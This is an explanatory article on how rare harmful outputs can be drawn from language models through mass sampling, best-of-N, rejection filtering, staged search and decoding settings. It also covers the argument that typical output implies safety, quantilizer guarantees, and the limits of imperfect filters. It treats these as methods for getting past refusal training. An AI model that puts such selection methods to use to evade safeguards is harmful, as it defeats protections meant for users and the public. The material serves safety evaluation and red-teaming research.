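# Getting rare harmful outputs from a language model by sampling, searching and filtering

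## How text is drawn from a model, and the argument from typical output

Chatbots, coding assistants and many other AI products run on large language models. A large language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for every piece of text that could come next. To produce a reply, software draws one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same question asked twice therefore usually gets two different replies, and a model that nearly always answers one way may occasionally answer very differently. Most evidence about a model's safety concerns the replies it nearly always gives. But anyone who can run the model can ask thousands of times, have a program reword the question, and keep only the replies they want.

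### From one token to a whole text

The pieces are tokens. A token, as *Context Collapse* (2026) defines it, is typically a word, a part of a word or a single character, depending on how the model's builders cut text up; "un", "der" and "stand" might each be one. Suppose a model gives "un" a probability of 0.02 as the next token, "der" 0.3 once "un" is in place, and "stand" 0.5 after both. The word "understand" then comes out with probability 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.003. Longer texts work the same way. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ of $L$ tokens,

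$$\Pr(y\mid x)=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\Pr(y_\ell \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{\ell-1}).$$

So a program that only ever predicts one token still fixes a probability for every text that its vocabulary can spell.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) describes the sampling loop step by step. The model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, based on the current text. The software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and drops the oldest token from the fixed window that the model reads. The loop repeats until the software draws an end marker or the reply reaches its maximum length. Each round depends only on the current text, so once an unlikely token is drawn, the model predicts what would follow it. One odd word near the start can therefore lead to an unusual reply in which every later token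 is ordinary given the text before it.

A model can also generate text without a random draw, by taking the most probable token at each step. This is called greedy decoding, and in principle it returns the same text on every run. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a toy example in which a model starts from "a" and adds "b", "c" and "d" this way. In ordinary sampling, a setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before each draw. Values below 1 sharpen them, which brings sampling closer to greedy decoding, and values above 1 flatten them, which moves it further away.

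Nazeri and colleagues picture all the possible replies to a prompt as a tree. Each branch is a token, each leaf is a finished reply, and the probability of a leaf is the product of the token probabilities along the path to it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and replies of 100 tokens, the tree has $10^{500}$ leaves. Even a reply that looks predictable is improbable. If each of its 100 tokens had a 90% chance, that exact text would turn up about once in 38,000 draws. So a class of texts, such as polite refusals or answers in French, can be typical, but it makes little sense to call a single text typical.

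Harmful replies are one such class, which Nazeri and colleagues define with a judge that labels each reply harmful or harmless. The judge may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. The harm probability, $p$, is the total probability of all the leaves that the judge labels harmful. Researchers can't add this up leaf by leaf, so they estimate it from samples or prove bounds on it. Either way, the judge's mistakes affect the result.

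Under plain sampling, $p$ is almost never exactly zero. The model's last step, a function called softmax, exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the total, and an exponential is never zero. Every text that the vocabulary can spell, including the most harmful, therefore has a positive probability. That fact alone is of almost no use for judging safety, since nobody will ever see an event with a probability of $10^{-300}$. But a person could easily find an event with a probability of $10^{-4}$ in an afternoon, and a handful of ordinary replies can't show which of the two cases applies.

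### Prompts, base models and safety-trained models

The prompt is the text that the user supplies before sampling starts. Early language models, called n-gram models, looked back only a few tokens, but current ones use everything in their context window, so a change of wording at the start can alter the probabilities of all the text that follows. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was unreliable at addition when the prompt contained only a bare sum, but did better when a few completed sums came first. The ability to add was already in the weights (the numbers set by training), though the model's usual replies to the bare sum did not show it.

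GPT-3 was originally a base model, meaning that its developers had trained it only to predict text. A base model continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. The prompt breaks off just before the name of the US president in 2006. The model continues with George W. Bush and the governor of Florida, then moves on to an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline in a gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties and some facts about the calendar for 2009. This is expected, because the model was trained to predict web pages and many web pages read like that.

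Companies turn a base model into an assistant by further training, which Lambert divides into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Preference fine-tuning adjusts its style and judgement to what people like. Developers collect human comparisons between replies, train a second model to predict those preferences, and train the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves performance on tasks where a program can check the answer. Developers also use such training to produce safety-trained models, which will probably refuse a harmful request.

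Safety training changes the probabilities of a model's possible continuations, but not which continuations are possible or how they are sampled. Nazeri and colleagues therefore describe harmful output after such training as much rarer but seldom impossible.

### The argument from typical output

A question on LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in AI risk, clearly expressed the idea that a text predictor is safe because its text is ordinary. *Is the work on AI alignment relevant to GPT* was posted in 2020, before most of this further training was in use. The questioner observed that the literature on AI safety was full of goals, utility functions, deception and escapes from confinement, and that GPT-3, a very large model for predicting text, seemed to have none of these.

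Daniel Kokotajlo was the first to answer, and said that much of the work was relevant. He wrote that GPT-3 was too stupid to do the frightening things, and that the point of the field was to prepare for systems that could. He also pointed to an argument about the "universal prior", an idealised predictor that considers every possible computer program and gives shorter ones more weight. According to this argument, some of the programs the predictor favours could steer its predictions to bad ends. Kokotajlo thought a distant successor, "GPT-N", would likely be catastrophic for that reason.

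Ben Garfinkel of the research organisation GovAI, commenting under the handle bmg, argued the other side. He was a practised critic of this literature, and Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published an interview with him on the subject in July 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He wrote that GPT-3 is good at producing text that would not surprise anyone who came across it online, and that training a larger model on more data makes the text even less surprising. On this view, any safety concerns would mostly be about misuse, or about people using the model as a starting point for building something more dangerous.

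Garfinkel's argument is better than it may look, because it implies that a more capable predictor produces more ordinary text. Most worries about AI grow with capability, so a reassurance based on the weaknesses of current models may not apply to the next one. Standard theory supports Garfinkel's reasoning. A model's average prediction error on its data can't fall below a certain floor, and the distance above that floor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's. At the floor, the two distributions are the same. Given the opening of a document, a perfect predictor of internet text would continue it the way such documents continue on the internet. Some of that text would be vile, but people already live with similar text online.

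Garfinkel added an analogy that he called intentionally silly. Imagine someone who worries about graphing calculators. This person says that your calculator is safe only because it is too stupid to see that killing you would help it multiply numbers, and that if people keep improving calculators without aligning their goals, graphing-calculator-N will kill you. That reasoning is clearly flawed, and Garfinkel suspected that the flaw came from using words like "goals" and "stupidity". He thought that talk of GPT-N might have a subtler version of the same flaw. He presented this as an initial view, knew that others had arguments about goal-directed processes arising inside a trained network, and acknowledged that his scepticism might be unfair.

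Kokotajlo replied that the two cases differ in how much people know about the systems' inner workings. Engineers wrote the calculator's operations directly and know how the next calculator will extend them, so they can be confident that it has no goals and almost no model of the world. With GPT-3, they know only that training reinforced a neural network for predicting words correctly, which determines what the network does on its training text but not how it does it. Kokotajlo was fairly confident that larger versions would come to contain a good model of the world, and rather uncertain whether they would have goals. He also raised a problem of underdetermination, which is that infinitely many models of the world fit any given dataset equally well but make different predictions about what comes next. Which one training produces depends on biases that nobody had described. He wrote that the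 result would be doom if those biases resembled the universal prior, though he thought they probably did not.

This argument succeeds as an answer to the analogy. It is a much weaker reason to expect harm, because its most alarming step depends on a condition that Kokotajlo himself thought unlikely to hold. But it does show that we can't infer from ordinary output that an ordinary process produced it.

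Rare text poses a separate problem, which can arise even if the model has no hidden goals. Prediction error is averaged over the training data, so a kind of passage that makes up a billionth of the data gets about a billionth of the weight. A model could predict such passages badly with almost no effect on its score. Training therefore constrains the model least on improbable text, which is also where Garfinkel's reassurance has the least support.

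Unusual prompts make things worse, even for a perfect predictor. RyanCarey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, compared models like GPT-3 to quantilizers. A quantilizer is a proposed kind of AI that takes some source of ordinary behaviour, such as human actions, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of it by some measure of usefulness. Its appeal is a guarantee: no disaster becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the source. For a language model, on Carey's comparison, $q$ is the probability that a human would have written the prompt. The arithmetic is short. If $A$ is a class of texts and the prompt $x$ has probability $q$, then

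$$\Pr(A\mid x)=\frac{\Pr(A \text{ and } x)}{\Pr(x)}\le\frac{\Pr(A)}{q}.$$

Suppose one human text in a billion belongs to some dreadful class, and the prompt is equally rare. The bound is then 1, which rules out nothing. Carey concluded that the guarantee is very weak, and a user can weaken it further by deliberately writing strange prompts.

The LessWrong thread contains an example of the problem. One commenter quoted a passage GPT-3 generated about itself, in which it claims to produce rhetoric without meaning and then says it has just lied. The passage is striking but not typical, and the commenter noted that the person who obtained it had done some cherry-picking.

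### Three claims that the argument can carry

"The model is safe because its output is unremarkable" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

It can mean that most of the text a model produces from the prompts people ordinarily write is harmless. Reading ordinary samples tests this claim directly, and Garfinkel's argument supports it well.

It can also mean that the model has no tendency toward harm. This is a claim about whatever in the weights produces the text, and it is the reading Kokotajlo is replying to. Samples are only indirect evidence about it, because a clean record is equally consistent with a harmless process and with one that acts differently in situations no tester tried. "Tendency" is also vague, and people may reasonably disagree about whether one harmful reply in ten thousand amounts to one.

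The claim can also mean that nobody can get harmful text out of the model, with any prompt, any settings and any number of attempts. One harmful output that someone could feasibly obtain refutes this version. Garfinkel never claimed it, and his exception for misuse makes sense only if people can put the model's text to harmful use. His argument also counts against it, because the internet contains threats, scams and instructions for crimes, and a model that predicts internet text accurately must give such text a probability in proportion to how often it appears.

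A patient user could still get something dangerous from a model that has no goals and whose everyday output is bland. A successful extraction disproves the claim that nobody can do it, but it is little evidence of how the model tends to behave. People arguing about jailbreaks (prompts that get a safety-trained model to comply with a harmful request) often confuse these two issues, and one side claims to have refuted something the other never asserted.

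Unlike GPT-3, the models that companies deploy today are safety-trained and often act as agents. Other software runs part of an agent's output as commands, so a rare bad reply may delete a file or send a payment. The premise about internet text no longer fits these models, because their developers have deliberately trained them away from it. But testers still make the same inference from typical output whenever they give a model a harmful request a few times, read a few refusals and record a pass.

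Such a pass can mean little. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's replies to a fixed prompt and saw no harmful replies at temperature 0.7 but four at temperature 1.0. At 99% confidence, the interval they use includes a harm probability of about 5% even when all of 100 sampled replies are harmless.

The simplest way to use a model's output distribution is to read a few replies at ordinary settings. A user can also keep drawing samples, or change the temperature and other decoding settings. A program can search for a prompt that makes a chosen output more probable. A scorer can rank $N$ samples and keep the top one, which is best-of-N, or a yes-or-no test can reject samples until one passes, which is rejection filtering. All of these methods, called "selection" here, leave the model's weights unchanged. Since almost no text has a probability of exactly zero, selection could reach nearly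 anything given unlimited draws. Real users have limited resources, and they also have to recognise the reply they want. Experiments are needed to find how improbable an output can be before selection can no longer find it with a practical amount of effort. The answer determines how strongly a record of unremarkable output supports the claim that a model is safe.

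## What many draws and a filter can add

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a certain prompt once in ten thousand draws. Anyone who sends the prompt once will almost certainly get something harmless. To see how someone who sends it $N$ times will fare, it is easiest to start with the chance of failure. One draw is harmless with probability $1-p$. If the draws are independent, all $N$ are harmless with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one harmful reply is

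$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

When $p$ is small, the chance of at least one hit in $N$ draws is very close to $1-e^{-Np}$, so it depends only on the product $Np$. A user needs about $0.7/p$ draws for an even chance of a hit and $3/p$ for a 95% chance. At $p=10^{-4}$, that is about 6,900 and 30,000 draws, and 10,000 draws give a 63% chance. A tester who sees $N$ harmless replies in a row can rule out, at 95% confidence, only harm probabilities above roughly $3/N$.

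The formula assumes that the draws are independent, which is reasonable when someone sends the same prompt to the same model with fresh random numbers each time. The assumption fails under greedy decoding, where every run returns the same text. It can also fail if a service stores and reuses its replies, or if earlier refusals stay in the context window. If the draws are correlated but each still has chance $p$ of a hit, the expected number of hits is still $Np$, but the hits may cluster and leave more users with none.

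The other important assumption is that $p$ is above zero and stays constant. Plain sampling keeps $p$ above zero, but software that discards the least likely tokens before sampling each one can reduce $p$ to zero for some texts, so no number of draws will produce them. A provider may also change the model or block the user partway through.

The formula applies to a single prompt. The average success rate over requests of unequal difficulty rises more slowly with more tries. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from mathematics problems. A model's average solve rate of 27% would imply 96% success within ten tries if all the problems were equally hard, but the measured rates imply 61%.

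### Filtering as conditioning

A harmful reply somewhere in a pile of ten thousand is of little use until someone finds it. Rejection filtering does this automatically, by drawing until a reply passes the test. Let $A$ be the class of texts that pass, and let $p$ be its total probability. The procedure returns a particular passing text $y$ on draw $k$ if the first $k-1$ draws fail and the next one is $y$. Adding up over all $k$ gives

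$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-p)^{k-1}\Pr(y\mid x)=\frac{\Pr(y\mid x)}{p}=\Pr(y\mid x,A).$$

Drawing replies until one passes the filter gives an exact sample from the model's own distribution, conditioned on passing. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* for a filter that accepts any reply whose score reaches a threshold. If each draw passes with probability $p$, the search takes $1/p$ draws on average, but about one search in twenty takes more than three times that.

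Filtering doesn't change the relative odds of any two texts that pass. If the model's harmful replies include a hundred vague rants for every workable plan, the filtered replies will too, unless the filter can tell rants from plans. Filtering neither adds competence nor removes it, so a reply that passes is as fluent as the model's replies of that kind normally are.

A prompt also conditions the model, but only on how the text begins. A filter can condition on anything that someone can check in the finished text, including how it ends. Conditioning on a rare prompt or a rarely passed filter means dividing by a small probability, which is also what weakened Carey's guarantee for unusual prompts. A user can type a one-in-a-billion prompt without drawing any extra samples, while a filter with a one-in-a-billion pass rate needs a billion draws on average for each text it passes.

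### The N-fold limit

Best-of-N has a fixed cost of $N$ draws, and the user gets the top-ranked reply even if none of them is any good. There is a simple limit on what this can do. The returned text has to be among the $N$ draws, and the chance that a particular text $y$ is among them is at most $N$ times its chance in a single draw. So

$$\Pr\nolimits_N(y\mid x)\le N\,\Pr(y\mid x),$$

and the same holds for any class of texts. This argument doesn't need the draws to be independent. It also doesn't matter who does the choosing: a perfect scorer can't beat the limit, and neither can a person who reads all $N$ replies.

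Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability that best-of-N returns a text $y$ when draws are independent and different texts never tie in score. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that one draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N returns $y$ when every draw scores no higher than $y$ but not every draw scores lower, which has probability $F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N$. A text at the very top of the ranking becomes nearly $N$ times as likely, as long as it remains rare. Most texts become less likely. With $N=100$, a rare text that outscores 90% of draws becomes about 340 times less likely, because a higher-scoring text nearly always turns up.

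Researchers often want a single figure for how far selection has moved the distribution, and they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average logarithm of the factor by which each returned text has gained. If scores form a continuum, a text at quantile $u$ gains a factor of $Nu^{N-1}$, and the average is

$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\ln\!\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For several years, papers on training from human feedback reported this expression as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which the scorer prefers. For any $N$, selection can at most make the preferred output certain, which is a divergence of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, but the formula gives 5.9 at $N=1{,}000$. The formula is accurate when each possible reply is so improbable that $N$ draws rarely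 contain a repeat, which is normal for long replies. For a question like "What is the capital of France?", the bound is already loose at around 20 draws.

The N-fold limit can be expressed in bits by taking logarithms to base 2, so that each bit is one doubling of probability. A million draws provide about 20 bits, which is plenty for many classes of text. There may be $10^{40}$ ways to word a harmful answer, and if each has a probability of $10^{-45}$, the class as a whole has a probability of $10^{-5}$ and requires 17 bits. A particular text is usually much harder to reach. If its tokens have a one-in-four chance on average (2 bits each), 20 bits are enough for ten tokens, or seven or eight words. A passage of 100 such tokens would take around $10^{60}$ draws, and increasing the number of draws a thousandfold extends the reachable length by only five tokens. The exception is text in which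 almost every token is highly predictable to the model, such as a 100-token reply with a 90% chance at every token, which requires just 15 bits.

### The same limit as a safety guarantee

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had proposed using this limit to make powerful AI systems safer. Carey compared GPT-3 to her proposal, the quantilizer, which chooses from the top fraction $q$ of a trusted source's actions. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely, so the expected harm can't rise by more than that factor either. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), choosing from the top 10% does at most ten times as much expected harm as trusting the source, and choosing from the top 1% at most a hundred times as much. The limit holds however the harm is spread over the actions, which is attractive because nobody has to know in advance how harmful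 each one is.

According to MIRI, quantilizing is also the best strategy that keeps this guarantee. If a strategy made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as in the source, and that action happened to cause all the harm, the guarantee would fail. Every safe strategy must therefore respect this cap on every action, and the most useful one gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows.

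A filter that accepts only replies scoring above a threshold, set so that a fraction $q$ of replies pass, is exactly a quantilizer. Best-of-N with $N=1/q$ is closely related and has the same cap on how much more likely it can make any output. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer this way, by sampling a generative model $N$ times and returning the top output. According to the paper, a system that imitates good people and samples only once is very unlikely to take over the world, but it is just as unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are improbable in the source.

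Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. There must be a limit to how much better an action can be than its score suggests, though it may be far worse. Any strategy that can choose an action with zero probability in the source has no guarantee. Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks (driving a car up a hill, making a robot hop, and pinball), each with a flawed score. They did better than systems trained to maximise the score in all three. They did clearly better than imitation of human players only on the hopping task, and only with $q=0.01$. On the other two they did somewhat worse than imitation, including at pinball, the only task that met the theorem's conditions. These results support quantilizing over maximising the score, but they are weak evidence for preferring it to imitating people.

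Taylor's guarantee limits the rise in the chance of harm to $N$-fold, even in the worst case, where the scorer happens to favour harmful actions. Someone looking for harmful text aims for that limit by deliberately choosing such a scorer. If each draw has a chance $p=10^{-4}$ of being harmful, the limit for ten thousand draws is 1, so the guarantee no longer constrains the chance of harm.

MIRI also acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This can happen when increases in probability multiply over successive choices. A single choice from the top tenth can make an outcome ten times as likely, so ten such choices in a row can make a particular sequence $10^{10}$ times as likely, even though each choice needs only about ten draws.

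### Selecting in stages

A searcher can use this compounding deliberately. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) illustrates the idea with coin flips. Thirty heads in a row has a probability of about one in a billion, even though each head has a probability of one half. Starting again after every tail would take around a billion attempts, but keeping the heads so far and flipping only the latest coin again takes 60 flips on average.

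Now take a kind of text with a probability of $10^{-9}$, and suppose that a reply reaches it through nine recognisable stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage is complete:

$$10^{-9}=\underbrace{0.1\times 0.1\times\cdots\times 0.1}_{9}.$$

Drawing whole replies takes a billion attempts on average. In the ideal case, a searcher who saves each partial success and draws new continuations from it needs about ten attempts at each of the nine stages, or 90 in all. But the one-in-ten chance will usually be an average over partial texts, some of which are dead ends, so a careful searcher keeps many partial texts at each stage. At 100 draws per stage the total is 900, and at 1,000 it is 9,000.

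This is consistent with the N-fold limit, which applies to complete draws from the original prompt. The later draws here start from openings the searcher has already selected. Each stage has its own limit, so the combined limit is the product of the stage limits, while the total computation is only the sum of what each stage uses.

Engineers have long used the method to estimate how often buildings and bridges would fail. Zuev tested it on an event with a known probability of $10^{-10}$, using 1,000 samples per level and keeping the top tenth each time. The method reached the event with 9,100 samples and gave an estimate of $1.58\times10^{-10}$. The same number of direct samples would almost certainly have contained no hits. The example was easy because the event occurred when the sum of two random numbers exceeded a threshold, so the sum itself showed how close each sample had come.

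Text rarely comes with such a gauge. Anyone who runs the model can easily resume from a partial success by feeding the partial text back in, though a commercial service may not allow this. Recognising a partial success is much harder, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains. A test that only labels finished replies doesn't help before the first hit, because it gives every failure the same label. The ideal score for a partial text would be the probability that it ends in the event, but computing that means summing over every possible continuation. Even for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens. Before the first token, the ideal score is the probability that the searcher could not measure to begin with. Training a second model to predict the score is also hard, because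 ordinary sampling yields only about one positive example per $1/p$ runs.

The saving depends on the kind of event. An AI agent that deletes important data may first open the folder, list the files, and then write the command, and a program could check for each step. If the event depends on one improbable word at the end, there may be no partial progress to save. Where researchers have a usable score, they can build estimators on the same decomposition, as in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026).

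### When the filter makes mistakes

All of this assumes that the filter makes no errors. Suppose harmful replies have a probability of $10^{-5}$, and the filter passes 90% of them along with one in a thousand harmless replies, which would make it a good classifier by most standards. A million draws will contain about 10 harmful replies, and the filter will pass about 9 of them. It will also pass about 1,000 harmless ones, so under 1% of the replies the user receives will be harmful.

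In general, if the filter detects a fraction $\tau$ of real hits and has a false-alarm rate of $f$, the share of accepted replies that are real is

$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p+f(1-p)}.$$

This value does not depend on $N$. Iyengar shows that when software picks at random among the accepted replies, the chance that it picks a real hit rises towards this value but never exceeds it. In the example, 3,000 draws give a 95% chance that at least one reply has passed the filter, and the chance of picking a real hit is by then close to its limit. For even half of the accepted replies to be real hits, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000. Missed hits matter much less, since a detection rate of 90% requires only about 11% more draws.

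Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same ceiling in programming. They sampled programs from models of different strengths, kept those that passed a limited set of tests, and ran the survivors through a fuller set. Weaker models had more false positives among their survivors, and even with unlimited draws, some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model. The ceiling disappears when the filter has no false positives, as with a program that checks formal proofs, but judges of harmful text do have them.

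The formula also implies that false positives become more common as the target becomes rarer. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Mining or Synthesis?* by having human experts re-check answers to mathematics problems that an automatic verifier had accepted. When the first accepted answer came within two attempts, 28% of the accepted answers were wrong, compared with 35% when it took three or four attempts and 49% when it took five to eight. Those are small values of $N$, so someone searching a million replies for a one-in-a-million event should expect a much higher share of false positives from a comparable filter. A scorer that ranks replies has a related weakness, since the top reply may be the one it has most overrated.

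An unreliable filter can still save a lot of work if someone checks the replies it passes. In the example with $p=10^{-5}$, a person would have to read 100,000 unfiltered replies on average to find each harmful one, but only about 112 filtered replies. A second automatic filter might do the checking instead. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, 89% of the replies that passed both would actually be harmful.

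However, two automatic judges are unlikely to make independent errors. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. If the second filter passes every reply that the first one passed, the share of real hits stays below 1%.

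## Changing the temperature and other decoding settings

A user who only draws and filters has to accept whatever probability the model gives each reply. Someone who controls the sampling software can change those probabilities before drawing anything, usually through the temperature. If the model gives token $i$ a probability $p_i$, sampling at temperature $T$ replaces it with

$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

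Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales, which gives about 0.990, 0.010 and 0.0001. A temperature of 2 takes square roots before rescaling, which gives about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. These changes multiply across tokens, so a reply that needs three such 1% tokens becomes about 400 times as likely per sample at temperature 2, and about 550,000 times less likely at temperature 0.5.

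A real vocabulary has far more than three tokens, which limits how high a temperature is useful. Suppose the example also had 50,000 nonsense tokens, each with a probability of one in a hundred million. At temperature 1, one of them would turn up about once in 2,000 draws. At temperature 2, they would together hold nearly 80% of the probability, and the text would become incoherent. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) reports a milder form of this even at temperature 1, where text from GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, drifted into incoherence. The paper attributes this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of improbable tokens.

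The usual remedy is truncation. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens at each step. Nucleus (top-p) sampling, introduced by Holtzman and colleagues, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. In the three-token example, a threshold of 0.95 would keep the first two tokens and drop the third, so any reply that needs the third becomes impossible. But truncation can also help a user reach unusual replies, because removing the nonsense makes higher temperatures usable.

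Lowering the temperature makes unlikely outputs even less likely. It brings out harmful text only where the most probable continuation is harmful, as when someone gives a base model the first half of a racist pamphlet.

### The most probable text is rarely a typical one

Long texts sampled at low temperature can differ from what the model usually writes, because low temperature favors the most probable sequences, and these can be atypical. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 100 flips, the most probable single sequence is 100 heads, but it almost never happens. Any given sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are about $10^{28}$ of them, and roughly 97% of runs contain between 50 and 70 heads.

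Information theorists call the sequences that do turn up the typical set. For length $L$, it contains every sequence $y$ with

$$\left|-\frac{1}{L}\log_2\Pr(y)-H\right|<\varepsilon,$$

where $H$ is the average surprise per symbol in bits and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. As $L$ grows, the set comes to hold nearly all the probability, spread over about $2^{LH}$ sequences. The theorem assumes a process that runs forever with unchanging statistics. A language model can end its text, so the theorem applies to it only loosely.

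In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched for the German translation that a machine translation model made most probable for each of 2,169 English sentences. Their search could be exact because every added token lowers a translation's probability, so the program could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Greedy decoding never returned an empty translation, but it missed the most probable one 73.6% of the time. Its translations still scored 29.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 2.1 for exact search.

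Much of this follows from multiplying token probabilities. If each of the 30 tokens in a good translation has an 80% chance, the whole translation has a probability of about one in 800. An empty translation has only one token, the end marker, so it is more probable than the good translation if that token has a probability above one in 800.

Stahlberg and Byrne saw the empty translations as a serious failure of the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attributed them more to the search for a single best text. They found that samples from translation models matched many statistics of the training data well, while the most probable translation had so little probability that it was essentially arbitrary. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, showed that even a perfect model can give its highest probability to a terrible text. Suppose a scientific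 paper could have $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, so that each has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. If one training example in a trillion is instead one of ten bad texts, a perfectly trained model gives those bad texts the highest probability, even though a user would have to draw about a trillion samples to see one.

Yoshida and colleagues also ran an exact search on LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, and found that the most probable reply was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions with further training, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. When LLaMA-7B's most probable reply was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer. This fits the explanation, because the probability for such questions is split among few good answers.

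Greedy decoding usually misses the most probable text, but it still favours very probable text, which can be repetitive. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue passages from the web for up to 200 tokens. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of the continuations ended in a loop, with the same phrase at least three times in a row, compared with 0.28% for human text and 0.22% for plain sampling. Each repetition made the next one more probable. Human writers rarely produce long runs of highly predictable words. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this may be because people avoid stating the obvious.

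Meister and colleagues' locally typical sampling builds on this. At each step it calculates the average surprise of the next token and keeps the tokens whose surprise is closest to that average. When many continuations are plausible, it may exclude the most probable token as well as the least probable ones. Human raters liked its stories about as much as those from nucleus sampling, so good text doesn't require keeping the most probable tokens.

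### Sharpening whole texts

Low temperature sharpens one token at a time and takes no account of where each token leads. A different operation sharpens the probabilities of complete texts:

$$\pi_\alpha(y\mid x)=\frac{\Pr(y\mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}\Pr(y'\mid x)^\alpha},\qquad \alpha>1.$$

Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that sharpening whole answers with exponent $\alpha$ is different from sampling at temperature $1/\alpha$, although people often assume they are the same. To adapt their example, suppose a model has four possible answers to a request. One begins with "No" and has probability 0.4, and the other three begin with "Yes" and have probability 0.2 each. At temperature 0.5, the odds of "No" to "Yes" as the first word are $0.4^2$ to $0.6^2$, so "No" falls from 40% to 31%. Sharpening whole answers with $\alpha=2$ gives odds of $0.4^2$ to $3\times0.2^2$, so "No"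 rises to 57%. Greedy decoding always starts with "Yes", so it misses the most probable answer.

Exact sampling from $\pi_\alpha$ is out of reach because the denominator covers every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that needs only the ratio between two probabilities. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier point in the text, and regenerates everything after it. It then replaces the old text $y$ with the new text $y'$ with probability

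$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\Pr(y'\mid x)^\alpha\, q(y\mid y')}{\Pr(y\mid x)^\alpha\, q(y'\mid y)}\right\},$$

where $q(y'\mid y)$ is the chance of proposing $y'$ when the current text is $y$. After ten such steps it moves on to the next block. With $\alpha=4$, this took about 8.84 times as many tokens as writing one answer normally. The method needs no training and no program to check answers.

Karan and Du tested it on MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). The table gives the percentage of each benchmark that two Alibaba base models solved in a single attempt. The last column gives the results for the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

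| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Whole-text sharpening | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
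| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

So a base model that solved half the mathematics problems with ordinary sampling could solve about three quarters of them with its weights unchanged. The model could already produce the correct solutions. When Karan and Du allowed many attempts per problem, ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-Math-7B eventually solved as many MATH500 problems as the sharpened version did. Sharpening made the model usually give answers that it had previously given only some of the time.

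It is less clear how much whole-text sharpening contributes. In every row, low temperature alone accounts for more than 60% of the improvement over ordinary sampling. The paper's largest gain, from 21.3% to 73.2% on HumanEval, came from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. Karan and Du call this a base model, but its developer had already trained it to follow instructions.

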